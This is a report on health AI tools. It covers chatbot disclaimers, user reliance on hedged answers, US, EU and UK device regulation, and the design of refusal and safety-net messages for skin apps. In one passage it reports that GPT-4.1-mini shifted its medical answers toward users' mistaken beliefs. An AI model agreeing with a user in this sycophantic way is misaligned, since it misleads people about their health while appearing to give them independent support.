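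The share of answers to the health questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so part of the fall could reflect the choice of starting point. But the average also fell in later years, from 12.4% in 2023 to 7.5% in 2024. Over the whole period, disclaimers appeared in 12.6% of answers about mental health, 4.8% of those about emergencies and 2.5% of those about the safety of medicines.

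The reported fall in disclaimers on medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, is doubtful. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers with any image, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only with skin photos, and with 3.1% of those. But Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them with 26.0% of skin photos, 26.9% of mammograms and 68.8% of chest X-rays. A simple average of the four models' rates is about 10%, which is still a fall from 2023, but a smaller one. Newer models have since replaced all four, and current rates may be different.

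The count also excluded advice to consult a doctor, which may be more useful than a reminder that a chatbot isn't a doctor. And the researchers used developer interfaces, which wouldn't show a notice that the consumer app displays under every conversation. A low count therefore doesn't mean that users saw no warning or advice.

More disclaimers may not help people recognise a case the chatbot can't judge. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives only 2 points out of 5 to an answer that hedges with a general "please consult a doctor". An answer gets 3 if it names what is missing, such as a chest X-ray. To get 5, it must separate what is established from what is only possible, explain the important sources of doubt and, where relevant, suggest a reasonable next step.

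### How people respond to hedges

Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this for dozens of phrases.

| How the answer begins | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

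The percentages go up in steps of 4, so each probably comes from only about 25 judgements, but the difference between the first row and the others is still large. "I believe it's" expresses some doubt, yet most people relied on the answer. A chatbot that can't judge a mole would need a much plainer statement than "I believe it's harmless".

Kim, Liao and colleagues tested hedges on medical questions in the 2024 study *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. The first-person phrase in its title made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal version ("there is an uncertainty, but...") was less effective, according to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026).

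A chatbot's answer can contain several claims, some much more certain than others. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether people benefit from seeing which parts of an answer are uncertain. They gave 192 US adults eight difficult medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, while the others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

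| Display | Agreed with the model | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading the uncertain words increased agreement with the model, including when it was wrong. The shading was based on the probability the model gave each word, which can be low because several other words would have fitted equally well. The shading may therefore draw attention to a harmless choice of phrase and leave a mistake unmarked if the model gave its words a high probability.

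Scores for each step had a different drawback, because people who saw them consulted outside sources less. They followed a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and also searched the web less, even though they were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display seemed informative enough to make outside sources unnecessary. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so people still needed to check them.

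Each display used a different method and design, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the amount of detail from the effect of its appearance. All the participants had a degree and had used language models before, so people with less education or experience might find the displays harder to use.

### Does explaining the risks help?

Zhou and colleagues tested a longer warning on 500 US adults. Four groups read cards before seeing five example health conversations. Each card described a risk of chatbots and illustrated it with a flawed answer. The cards covered general or health-specific risks, with or without an explanation of how language models produce such errors. A fifth group saw only "AI can make mistakes" below the conversations.

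Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among people who read the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the short notice, a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general cards did. Explaining how the errors arise had no clear additional effect.

The cards didn't make people more confident about when to use a chatbot. People who had the cards rated their confidence at 3.85 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.97 for those with the short notice, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In written comments, many concluded that they should check important information, but few described what they would check or how. One participant said that examples had seemed fine "before it was pointed out what was wrong with them". With a real diagnosis, nobody is there to point out the mistake.

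The warning's effect depended on how much people already knew about language models. With only the short notice, those who knew least trusted the models most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered this group's trust the most, but only people who knew more became more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

Lower trust may still be useful if people had trusted chatbots too much. After reading the cards, participants were less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions, though not for companionship. But the experiment measured attitudes after a single session and didn't test whether anyone made better decisions. Every group saw at least one warning, so the results can't show whether the warning "AI can make mistakes" has any effect on its own.

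### When the chatbot agrees with the user

Someone who asks about a symptom often already has a diagnosis in mind. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI agrees or disagrees with that diagnosis. They gave 81 people eight short descriptions of an illness, each with three possible diagnoses. For each description, participants chose a diagnosis, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard a recommendation and then chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance so that half agreed with the participant's first choice and half didn't, whatever that choice was.

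| The AI's recommendation | Participants who changed their diagnosis | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first choice | 1.2% | +0.96 |
| Disagreed with the first choice | 45.7% | −0.09 |

People became much more confident when the AI agreed with them, even though its agreement was unrelated to whether they were right. When it disagreed, they changed nearly half of their diagnoses, so a mistaken AI could also lead people to abandon a correct one. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no measurable difference.

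Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the uneven change in confidence as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports an existing belief. But the small average change after disagreement combines two groups. People who kept their diagnosis became 0.36 points less confident, while those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. The people whose confidence in their first choice fell most may simply have switched, which would make those who kept theirs look resistant to contrary evidence.

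Participants were mostly under 35, many came from the researchers' own networks, and they were judging somebody else's symptoms. A person who fears cancer or hopes to rule it out may react more strongly, or may trust their own knowledge of their body over the AI.

In the experiment, the researchers decided in advance whether the AI would agree, but users of a real chatbot can influence its response. When Li, Sanchez and colleagues added a user's mistaken or differing belief to medical exam questions, GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, systematically shifted its answers. Someone who uploads a photo and types "I think this is just a wart, is that right?" may therefore make the chatbot more likely to agree, then take its agreement as independent support. A chatbot that can't judge the photo would do less harm by saying so before it comments on the user's theory.

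## What do regulators require a tool to tell its users?

Regulators mostly require companies to list a health tool's limitations in its instructions. None of the main laws in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom explicitly requires a tool to recognise that a particular photo or recording is outside its competence. EU device law comes closest by requiring some home-use devices to warn the user if they fail to produce a valid result.

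The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Text | Status | Detect an unfamiliar input? | Warn the user at that moment? | List limitations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule for over-the-counter ECG software | Binding | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Yes |
| US guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, not binding | No | Recommended in general terms | Recommended |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Not explicitly | Yes, "where appropriate", if there is no valid result | Yes |
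| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Law, but not yet applicable to medical devices | Not explicitly | No | Yes, for professional users |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations | Binding | No | No | Yes |
| International principles for machine learning | Voluntary | No | No | Recommended |

### When does US law treat an app as a medical device?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and US law defines a device largely by its purpose. Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but not if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle.

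Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), an app that reminds people to keep out of strong sunlight, which may help reduce the risk of skin cancer, is a wellness product. An app that rates a mole for melanoma is not, because a product loses wellness status if it refers to a specific disease for diagnosis or tells users to take a specific medical step. FDA considers the product's advertising, screens and functions as well as its label.

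When a reading falls outside the usual range, a wellness product may suggest that seeing a health professional could help, but the notice can't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. These limits rule out much of what makes safety-net advice useful. "A professional may be able to help you understand this reading" would probably be acceptable. The product would become a medical device if it said, "See a doctor this week, because this mole could be a melanoma."

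The boundary is still unclear in places. The law firm Covington expects the January revision to help some makers of wearables but finds ambiguities that may make it hard to apply (*FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products*, 2026). FDA updated its guidance on clinical decision support software the same day (Boubker, 2026, *Digital Health Policy*). US law exempts some of that software, but only if it supports health professionals, so a skin app that advises patients doesn't qualify.

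Under a separate policy on mobile apps, FDA also doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that matches a checklist of common symptoms to possible conditions and advises users when to see a doctor. A symptom checker could therefore list melanoma without FDA review, while an app that suggested melanoma from a photo would need review.

### The rule for over-the-counter ECG software

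The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A new type of device starts in class III, the strictest, even if its risk is low. A company can request a lower class through De Novo classification. Apple made this request for its watch's ECG app on 14 August 2018, and the FDA put the app in class II four weeks later.

Class II devices often have to meet special controls, conditions that FDA writes for a particular type of device. FDA's *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Electrocardiograph Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022) contains the controls for this type. They also apply to Apple's competitors, which can use a quicker process if they show that their software is substantially equivalent to a product already on the market.

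FDA identified four risks and matched each with safeguards.

| Risk | Required safeguards |
|---|---|
| A poor signal causes the software to miss an irregular rhythm | Clinical testing, testing with users, labelling |
| The user misreads the result or relies on it too much, and ignores acute symptoms or changes their treatment | Testing with users, labelling |
| A false negative delays care | Clinical testing, software checks, tests on recordings with known diagnoses, labelling |
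| A false positive leads to unnecessary procedures | The same as for a false negative |

The clinical tests must show that the software can obtain recordings good enough to analyse. But the rule doesn't explicitly require the software to reject a bad recording or to have an "inconclusive" result like the one in Apple's app. The company must list known "situations in which the device may not operate at an expected performance level".

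Read literally, the rule therefore allows a company to mention pacemakers in the instructions and still let the software classify recordings from people who have one. FDA reviewers might object to that design, since the company must also analyse its software's hazards, but the rule leaves that decision to them.

The company must also report the software's sensitivity and either its specificity or the share of its positive results that are correct. The rule doesn't specify how to count inconclusive recordings. The gap between the two studies of the Apple Watch's accuracy suggests that this choice can matter a great deal.

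A related rule, AGORA's *Photoplethysmograph analysis software for over-the-counter use*, covers software that looks for irregular rhythms in the pulse, which a watch measures by shining light into the skin. Like the ECG rule, it describes a class II device that provides information but not a diagnosis. Companies must show in laboratory tests that the device can detect whether its signal is good enough. This is closer to requiring a tool to recognise an unsuitable input, but it applies only to signal quality, so a clean recording of an unfamiliar rhythm would pass.

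### Can people tell whether a tool is for them?

The ECG rule has a stronger requirement for communication. The company must show through user testing that people can operate the software after reading only the labelling, interpret its output correctly and understand when to seek care.

FDA has developed more detailed methods for testing the labels of drugs sold without a prescription. In a label comprehension study, people read the label and answer questions about it, often by deciding what a person in a short story should do. FDA advises companies to include people with low literacy. In a self-selection study, people decide whether the product is right for them, and researchers compare each person's decision with their medical history.

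People can pass a comprehension test and still fail a self-selection test. Suppose a skin app's label excludes sores that bleed, and 100 people with a bleeding sore read it. Ninety correctly answer that the app doesn't cover bleeding sores, but 30 of them think their own sore is a scratch and would photograph it anyway. If the other ten would also use the app, comprehension is 90% but correct self-selection is only 60%. The self-selection figure matters more for safety, but the ECG rule doesn't explicitly require it.

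A December 2024 FDA rule allows a company to sell certain drugs without a prescription if buyers meet a condition beyond reading the label, such as answering a questionnaire that checks whether the drug suits them. A skin app could likewise ask about age, bleeding and the part of the body before accepting a photo.

Questions like these can screen out only what users can observe. Someone with Merkel cell carcinoma doesn't know they have it, so a label that excludes rare cancers can't help them decide whether to use the app.

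### What FDA advises for devices that use AI

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is the agency's most detailed text on this subject, but it is still a draft marked "not for implementation". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA aims to finish it in the fiscal year ending September 2027. Even final guidance contains recommendations that companies can meet in other ways.

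In the draft, FDA recommends that labelling describe all known limitations, the data behind the model and its performance in important subgroups. Patients count as users if they interpret the result or act on it, so they should get material on risks and limitations at a suitable reading level. FDA also recommends giving people information "at the time that it is needed", for example through an on-screen warning. A company could do this by warning a user about a particular photo, but the draft doesn't specifically call for such warnings.

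FDA's draft gives the example of a rare form of a disease that appeared in only a few training cases. FDA suggests that users may benefit from knowing about this limitation when the model's diagnosis is that rare form. But the model never outputs a disease that is missing from its training data, so a warning tied to that diagnosis would never appear.

FDA also warns that telling users about a serious clinical risk may not be enough to control it, including a risk that affects only some groups. For example, if an app often misses cancer on dark skin, a warning in the instructions may not make the app acceptable to sell. The company might have to improve the model or exclude users with dark skin.

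### Two skin apps with the same model

The draft also addresses apps that refuse photos, some of which use a quality filter to discard poor images before the model analyses them. FDA is concerned that the discarded images may be difficult cases. In FDA's example, two skin apps use the same diagnostic model, but one has a stricter filter. That app may seem more accurate just because it filters out hard photos.

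Suppose each app receives photos of 100 cancers.

| | Stricter filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Photos discarded | 30 | 5 |
| Cancers detected among the rest | 63 of 70 (90%) | 76 of 95 (80%) |
| Cancers detected, if every discarded photo counts as a miss | 63 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

The app with the higher advertised accuracy detects 13 fewer cancers. The FDA recommends that companies report the share of photos their filter discards and repeat the analysis under the worst-case assumption in the last row. They should also examine the discarded photos to check that the filter isn't removing hard cases. Audits of consumer apps rarely report these figures, so companies would fill a gap by following this recommendation.

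The worst case is harsh on an app whose refusals send people to a doctor. It also doesn't measure the opposite problem, in which the filter accepts a photo that the model can't judge. To measure that, a company would have to test the app on diseases it wasn't trained to recognise. The draft doesn't specifically recommend this, though it does recommend testing how the model performs when its inputs change in foreseeable ways.

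### Proposals for chatbots

In August, FDA (2026) released a discussion paper for comment on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The paper isn't guidance and changes no policy. It proposes testing these devices on ten kinds of ability, much as medical boards test doctors, according to a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

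Three of the ten directly concern abstention. A device would have to stay within its scope when users push it to go further, recognise emergencies, and express doubt or defer to a clinician when appropriate. False confidence, refusing questions the device could have answered, and sending everybody to the emergency department would all count as safety failures. Of the FDA texts discussed here, only this one treats wrong answers and needless refusals as parts of the same problem.

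The paper would require more testing the more independently a device acts and the more harm a wrong output could do. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy would rank low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital would rank high, even if the device added "talk to your doctor". Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that tools for patients could rank as riskier than tools for professionals, because patients may not recognise a wrong output.

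FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI by September 2027, but it may not have the legal authority to adopt every idea in the paper. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the paper doesn't address this question, and that its proposals for monitoring devices after sale may require new powers. A US senator has since released a draft bill that would give FDA new authority over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

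### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or predicting disease. Software that informs diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa, so an independent body must assess it before sale. It belongs in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. Some apps that their manufacturers self-certified under the older, looser rules can stay on the market until the end of 2028 if they meet certain conditions.

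The instructions must state who and what the device is for, along with its remaining risks. Instructions for lay users must also explain when to consult a health professional. The law therefore requires a basic form of safety-net advice, but the company can put it in a manual instead of on the results screen.

The regulation's first annex requires devices for lay people to include, "where appropriate", a procedure that lets users check that the device will work as intended at the time of use. If applicable, the procedure must also warn them when the device "has failed to provide a valid result".

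This wording clearly covers a photo too blurred to analyse, but it doesn't settle whether it also covers a rare cancer that an app confidently labels an ordinary mole. A company could argue that the app did produce a result, and that some wrong results are unavoidable. A regulator could reply that no result is valid for a disease the app was never built to judge. The regulator's reading would come close to requiring out-of-distribution detection.

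The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment. Providers must describe the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks, and design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist relying on it too much and override it. The Act also requires such systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, but it doesn't specifically require them to detect unfamiliar inputs.

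These duties don't fit home use well. The Act directs the information to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that runs a skin classifier is a deployer, but someone who uses one to check their own mole is not. Human oversight also depends on having someone competent available to override the system.

The high-risk duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest, so they don't yet bind skin apps under either date. Another Commission proposal, from December 2025, would move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly. Since August 2026, a simpler duty has required providers to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. A chatbot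 can meet this duty without telling users what it can't judge.

### The United Kingdom and international principles

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces regulations from 2002 that follow an older EU directive. These regulations require instructions and warnings but do not include the EU's newer duty to warn lay users about invalid results. Many health apps still fall into class I, where the company itself declares that its product complies. For several years, the MHRA has planned to move some of this software into higher classes.

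MHRA guidance from 2023 advises companies to define precisely what their software does, for whom and in what setting. Without this definition, neither the company nor the regulator can determine which inputs are out of scope. In 2024 the MHRA, FDA and Health Canada published joint principles on transparency, which encourage developers to consider when users need information and what it should contain. FDA and MHRA officials were still discussing better frameworks for generative AI in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

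In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published ten principles of good machine learning practice, building on a 2021 list from FDA, Health Canada and the UK's MHRA. One principle is that developers should give users clear information, including acceptable inputs and known limitations. Another, which FDA cites in its draft guidance, concerns the performance of the "Human-AI team" and not just the model.

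Under that second principle, a home app's "team" is the model and a lay user, so a proper test would measure whether people with a dangerous condition seek care after using the app. But the principles are voluntary and set no test or minimum score.

### Disclaiming a diagnosis while offering one

Many apps name skin diseases but state that they don't provide a diagnosis. A product with this disclaimer can still be regulated as a medical device. The ECG rule describes software that "is not intended to provide a diagnosis", yet FDA regulates that software as a class II device. In its guidance, the MHRA also rejects general disclaimers such as "this is not a medical device" if a company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

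The same sentence can appear on a product that FDA has reviewed and on one it has never seen, which is confusing for users.

The enforcement gap arises partly because companies first decide for themselves whether their products are medical devices. A developer who considers an app a wellness product can publish it without asking FDA, and the agency has said it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to determine whether they are devices. An app that names cancers doesn't qualify for this policy, but FDA has to notice the app before it can act. App stores also change quickly, as the *Annals* study found.

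In 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled cases against marketers of two skin apps, Mole Detective and MelApp. It had accused them of claiming without adequate evidence that the apps could detect melanoma. The settlements barred such claims unless the companies had reliable scientific support, and required payments of $3,930 and $17,963. Payments that small are unlikely to deter a company with a successful app. The cases concerned advertising, so they didn't establish what an app must do with a photo it can't judge.

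General-purpose chatbots raise a harder legal question. The FDA regulates devices, not language models as such, and a company can market a chatbot for general use without mentioning diagnosis. RAPS reports that an FDA scientist said one challenge of generative AI is defining the intended use of a product that accepts open-ended inputs. A skin app and a chatbot can give a user the same diagnosis from the same photo, even though only the skin app's maker clearly intended its product to judge moles.

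Few people may be using generative AI that the FDA has reviewed. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics describes one clearance, for UpDoc in December 2025, but UpDoc works under a clinician's supervision and follows a fixed protocol behind its conversational interface.

### Should the rules be stricter?

The case for stricter rules is that users can't always apply a general limitation to a particular photo. A manual may state that the app doesn't cover rare cancers, but its reader can't tell whether a spot is one. Only a check at the time of use can help that person, and only the company can build it. Regulators could require such a check through special controls. If FDA authorised an over-the-counter skin app by the same route as Apple's ECG software, it could write controls that require testing with diseases the app doesn't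 cover, and later apps of that type would have to meet them too.

The main technical objection is that nobody knows how to meet a demanding standard. Lai and colleagues' detector caught only about a quarter of the photos of unfamiliar skin diseases in its largest test. Requiring every app to catch 90% would probably remove all of them from sale, but requiring only "a detector" would be too easy to satisfy, because an app could comply by rejecting only obviously irrelevant photos, such as pictures of cats. Regulators could instead require companies to measure and publish their catch rate for each kind of unfamiliar input, then decide whether it is high enough for the app's purpose.

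Coleman (2024), in *Healthcare AI Regulation*, a report for a US think tank, warns that misdirected rules can make technology more expensive and reduce the medical advances that policymakers want. Coleman also objects to rules that repeat existing ones or ignore differences in risk. These criticisms apply more to a uniform duty for all health software than to a specific test for apps that assess possible cancers.

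The cost of such a test depends on how much detail regulators want. To estimate a catch rate of about 90% to within 5 percentage points either way, a company needs roughly 140 photos of unlisted diseases:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 138$$

A company could probably collect 140 cases across dozens of rare diseases, but collecting 140 of each would be impractical. A pooled figure, however, could hide a complete failure on one disease. FDA makes a similar compromise for subgroups in its draft. It asks for a reasonable number of patients in each subgroup but requires full statistical power only if the company makes a specific claim about that group.

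Strict rules could also reduce people's access to help. According to RAPS, a speaker at an FDA advisory meeting on generative AI argued that technology has to reach rural communities, older people and others who live far from care. An imperfect app may be better than nothing for someone who can't see a dermatologist, but that person is also less able to act on a refusal or get a second opinion on a wrong answer. The need for access therefore supports apps that work well for such people, but only weakly supports apps that haven't been tested on them.

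More mandatory warnings may not help either. People who see the same notice on every result may stop reading it, and the longer warning that Zhou and colleagues tested didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. This is a good objection to adding disclaimers, but it applies much less to a warning that appears only when the app has found a problem, unless false alarms are so frequent that users ignore it.

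FDA's discussion paper suggests another way to limit costs, which is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to developers and has long advocated this approach, argues that monitoring catches failures that nobody could predict. The argument is strong in the case of unfamiliar inputs, since a company learns what people photograph only after launch. But the company behind a home app seldom learns the true diagnosis. It could count the photos its app refused, but it would need follow-up data from users or clinics to find out how many cancers the app had called harmless.

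Stricter rules could widen the enforcement gap. Companies that register their apps would be at a disadvantage if they had to pay for tests and display the apps' failures while competitors with a disclaimer did neither. Regulators could reduce this problem by checking the apps that already name diseases before adding duties for companies that comply. They could start without new definitions, because an app that displays "melanoma: 98%" already falls within the US definition of a device.

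## What should the message say, and what should happen next?

Developers can write better refusal messages without waiting for regulators. But the main experiments on refusals used chatbot questions, wildlife photos and hospital cases, and none involved people worried about their own skin. A skin app's design therefore has to combine tested parts, advice borrowed from doctors and some inference.

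### Four checks and a question

The app can run four checks on each photo and stop at the first one that fails.

| Check | What the user sees if it fails | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Is the image usable? | What is wrong with the photo and how to fix it | Software can measure blur and bad lighting; the wording is inferred |
| Is it the right kind of picture? | What the app can check | The best detectors reject nearly all faces and everyday objects; the wording is inferred |
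| Is the case familiar? | No diagnosis or percentage, and advice on who should look at the skin | Tests show that detectors miss most unlisted skin diseases; the wording is inferred |
| Is the answer confident? | The conditions that look alike, with advice suited to the most dangerous one | Longer lists include the right condition more often; the advice is inferred |

The app should check photo quality first because a bad photo can distort the later checks. The detector may flag a blurred mole as unfamiliar, so an app that checked familiarity first could send someone to a doctor when they only needed to hold the phone still and retake the photo. Familiarity should come before confidence because the model's confidence means little for a disease it wasn't trained on. This reasoning is based on how the scores work, not on an experiment comparing different orders.

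Before the user takes a photo, the app should ask about warning signs such as bleeding, rapid growth or fever. There is some support for this, since SkinVision became more accurate when it combined the photo with people's answers. If every photo fails, the app can still use the answers to give useful advice about a bleeding mole that it can't assess.

### Does a diagnosis help people choose what to do?

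A refusal withholds the name of the condition, which many people open the app to learn. A Google experiment published in *JAMA Dermatology* in 2026 suggests that the name helps less than they might expect. Two of its researchers describe it in *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026). The researchers asked 2,345 people in the US to look at photos and medical histories of real patients, imagine that each case was their own, name the condition and choose what to do next.

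One group used web searches or whatever else they normally would. A second used a prototype app that displayed three to seven possible conditions, with textbook pictures and information about symptoms and treatment. A third saw the same screens, but the conditions came from a panel of dermatologists instead of the AI. Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026) reports that participants made 11,725 judgements in total. Healio's *AI app use increased patient understanding of skin conditions* (2026) gives the results for all three groups.

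| | Usual search | AI's list | Dermatologists' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a condition | 41.21% | 62.26% | 61.76% |
| Named a correct condition | 7.86% | 22.79% | 36.20% |
| Chose the right next step | 60.10% | 58.87% | 62.95% |

The AI's list nearly tripled the share of cases that people named correctly. It also made people more willing to guess, so the share they named wrongly rose from about 33% to about 39%. Even with the dermatologists' list, people named about 26% of cases wrongly. Rory Sayres told Healio that every condition on that list was correct, so many of these people seem to have given a name that wasn't on it.

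The AI's list did not significantly improve people's choice of next step. The dermatologists' list did, but it raised correct next steps by only 3 percentage points, compared with 28 for correct names. (Sayres and Liu give 63.5% for that group's next steps, slightly more than the news reports.) In the AI group, 30% of choices were less urgent than a dermatologist would have advised, compared with 27% in the search group. If all the other mistakes were choices that were too urgent, those fell from about 13% to 11%, so the app may have shifted some errors from too urgent to not urgent enough, which is more dangerous.

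Sayres and Liu suggest that the app's information was too general. Dermatologists had written it for each condition without knowing how severe the particular case was, and the app was designed to leave the decision to the user. The experiment is good evidence that a condition's name alone does little to improve decisions. It can't show that advice on what to do would work better, because no group received such advice. The participants were also judging strangers' skin, and the app never refused a case.

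Still, the results are encouraging for someone designing a refusal. An app doesn't need to identify a rash to ask about fever, explain which changes are dangerous, or set a time limit for seeing a doctor.

### What each part of the message has to do

Family doctors (GPs) often send patients home without a firm diagnosis and use safety-net advice to make this safer. Roger Neighbour, who coined the term in 1987, had doctors ask themselves what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then. An app that has declined to assess a photo can't answer the first question, so its message needs to answer the other two well.

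*Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest guide to wording this advice, with 15 recommendations based on a review of 95 documents. Only two of the documents were randomised trials, and more than half of the research articles were qualitative studies, so the review is better evidence for why advice might work than for how well it works. The review also found that written advice was no substitute for a conversation, which an app usually can't offer.

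The message should begin with the reason for the refusal, in plain words. The review found that when doctors explained their uncertainty, patients understood advice better and felt more confident about returning. The stated reason has to match the check that failed. A language model's explanation of why it abstained can be wrong, so developers should write the explanation for each check in advance.

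The message should also state clearly that getting no result doesn't mean nothing is wrong, though this may not be enough on its own. In the hospital experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians confirmed that a deferral wasn't an opinion about the patient, yet they still missed more treatments. They rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI), so noticing the difficulty didn't prevent the mistakes. An app could make the refusal harder to overlook by putting an unassessed mole at the top of the user's list, above the ones it rated low risk. This suggestion is an inference, and developers would need to test it.

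Safety-net advice fails if patients don't understand it or if it is too vague, according to *How does safety netting for lung cancer symptoms help patients to reconsult*. "See a doctor if you're worried" is vague because it doesn't tell users what should worry them. Friedemann Smith and colleagues recommend naming the signs that should cause concern and giving practical instructions for self-care. Pairing a warning with something patients can do increases their sense of control and confidence in their abilities.

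Apps have an advantage here because they can demonstrate a check. One example from the review is the tumbler test for meningococcal disease, a dangerous infection. The person presses a glass against a rash to see whether the spots fade. Demonstrations of such tests showed people what to look for more clearly than spoken or written instructions alone. Pictures and colour coding also helped people who found written information difficult. An app could play a short video of the test and let the user save the advice.

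Apps can also give the advice every time, which doctors often don't. *Safety netting advice for respiratory tract infections in out-of-hours primary care* analysed videos of 77 consultations. Doctors gave safety-net advice in 26, limited advice in 33 and none in 18. Those 26 patients included 10 of the 14 who received an antibiotic prescription, including delayed ones, but only 16 of the 63 who didn't. An app that refuses a photo could easily leave its users like the patients without a prescription, who were less likely to know what to watch for. Apps should include the advice with ordinary results too, because the familiarity check misses most unlisted diseases.

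Without a limit on retakes, people could keep trying until the app wrongly accepts a photo of an unfamiliar disease. If, for illustration, each retake fixed half of the remaining bad photos, two retakes would fix 75% of the bad photos and two more would fix only another 19%. Two therefore seems a reasonable limit, but a developer would have to measure the real success rate. If the photo is clear but the condition is unfamiliar, the app shouldn't offer a retake.

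After two failed retakes, the app should tell the user to see a clinician instead of repeating the tips on lighting. Some lesions are hard to photograph however careful the user is, and dermatologists interviewed for *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies* (Jones, Calanzani and colleagues, 2025) expected patients to struggle with image quality.

Finally, the message must give users a way to reach that clinician and make clear who is responsible for following up. Users may assume that the app has alerted a doctor. They may also hesitate to go back about a spot a doctor has already seen. The review found that patients feared looking like time-wasters if they returned with the same symptoms. An explicit invitation from the doctor made returning easier. An app can't invite users back on the doctor's behalf, but it can tell them that going back is sensible.

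It can also give users something to bring to a clinician. In an earlier study that Sayres and Liu describe, 110 people in California used a skin app on their own skin concerns and then saw a clinician immediately. They could open the app during the consultation, and clinicians reported that it was helpful 92% of the time. That app displayed possible conditions, so a saved, dated photo and a list of symptoms alone may help less.

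### Four sample messages

These messages are illustrations, and their wording is untested. Clinicians would have to set the warning signs and time limits for each country.

For a blurred photo:

> This photo is too blurred to check, so we can't tell whether the spot is harmless. Move into daylight, hold the phone a hand's width away and tap the spot on the screen to focus. You can try twice more. If the spot is bleeding, growing or changing colour, book a doctor's appointment this week without waiting for a better photo.

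For a photo that doesn't seem to show skin:

> This doesn't look like a close-up of skin. The app can check one spot or rash at a time. If you chose the wrong picture, pick another. If this is your skin, we can't tell whether it is healthy, so show it to a doctor this week.

The last sentence is there because the check can be wrong. An open sore may look so unusual that the detector misclassifies it as an object, and the user should then get more than a request for a different picture.

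For an unfamiliar rash:

> We can't assess this rash. The photo is clear, but it doesn't look like the rashes this app was tested on, so another photo won't help. The rash may still need treatment. Show it to a pharmacist or doctor if it is spreading, or if it hasn't started to clear within a week. Get medical help today if your skin is blistering or peeling. Call an ambulance if you have trouble breathing, a swollen face or tongue, or a fever with spots that don't fade under a glass. We won't contact a doctor for you. Save this photo to show at your appointment.

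For an unfamiliar mole that is bleeding:

> Have a doctor examine this mole this week. You told us it bleeds, and a bleeding mole needs an examination whatever an app finds. We couldn't assess your photo because the mole looks unlike the ones this app was tested on. It may be harmless, but we can't tell. Mention the bleeding when you book. We won't contact the doctor for you. If a doctor has already seen the mole and it bleeds again, go back.

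This message begins with the action the user should take because the bleeding matters more than the failed photo, and a user who reads only the first sentence will still know what to do.

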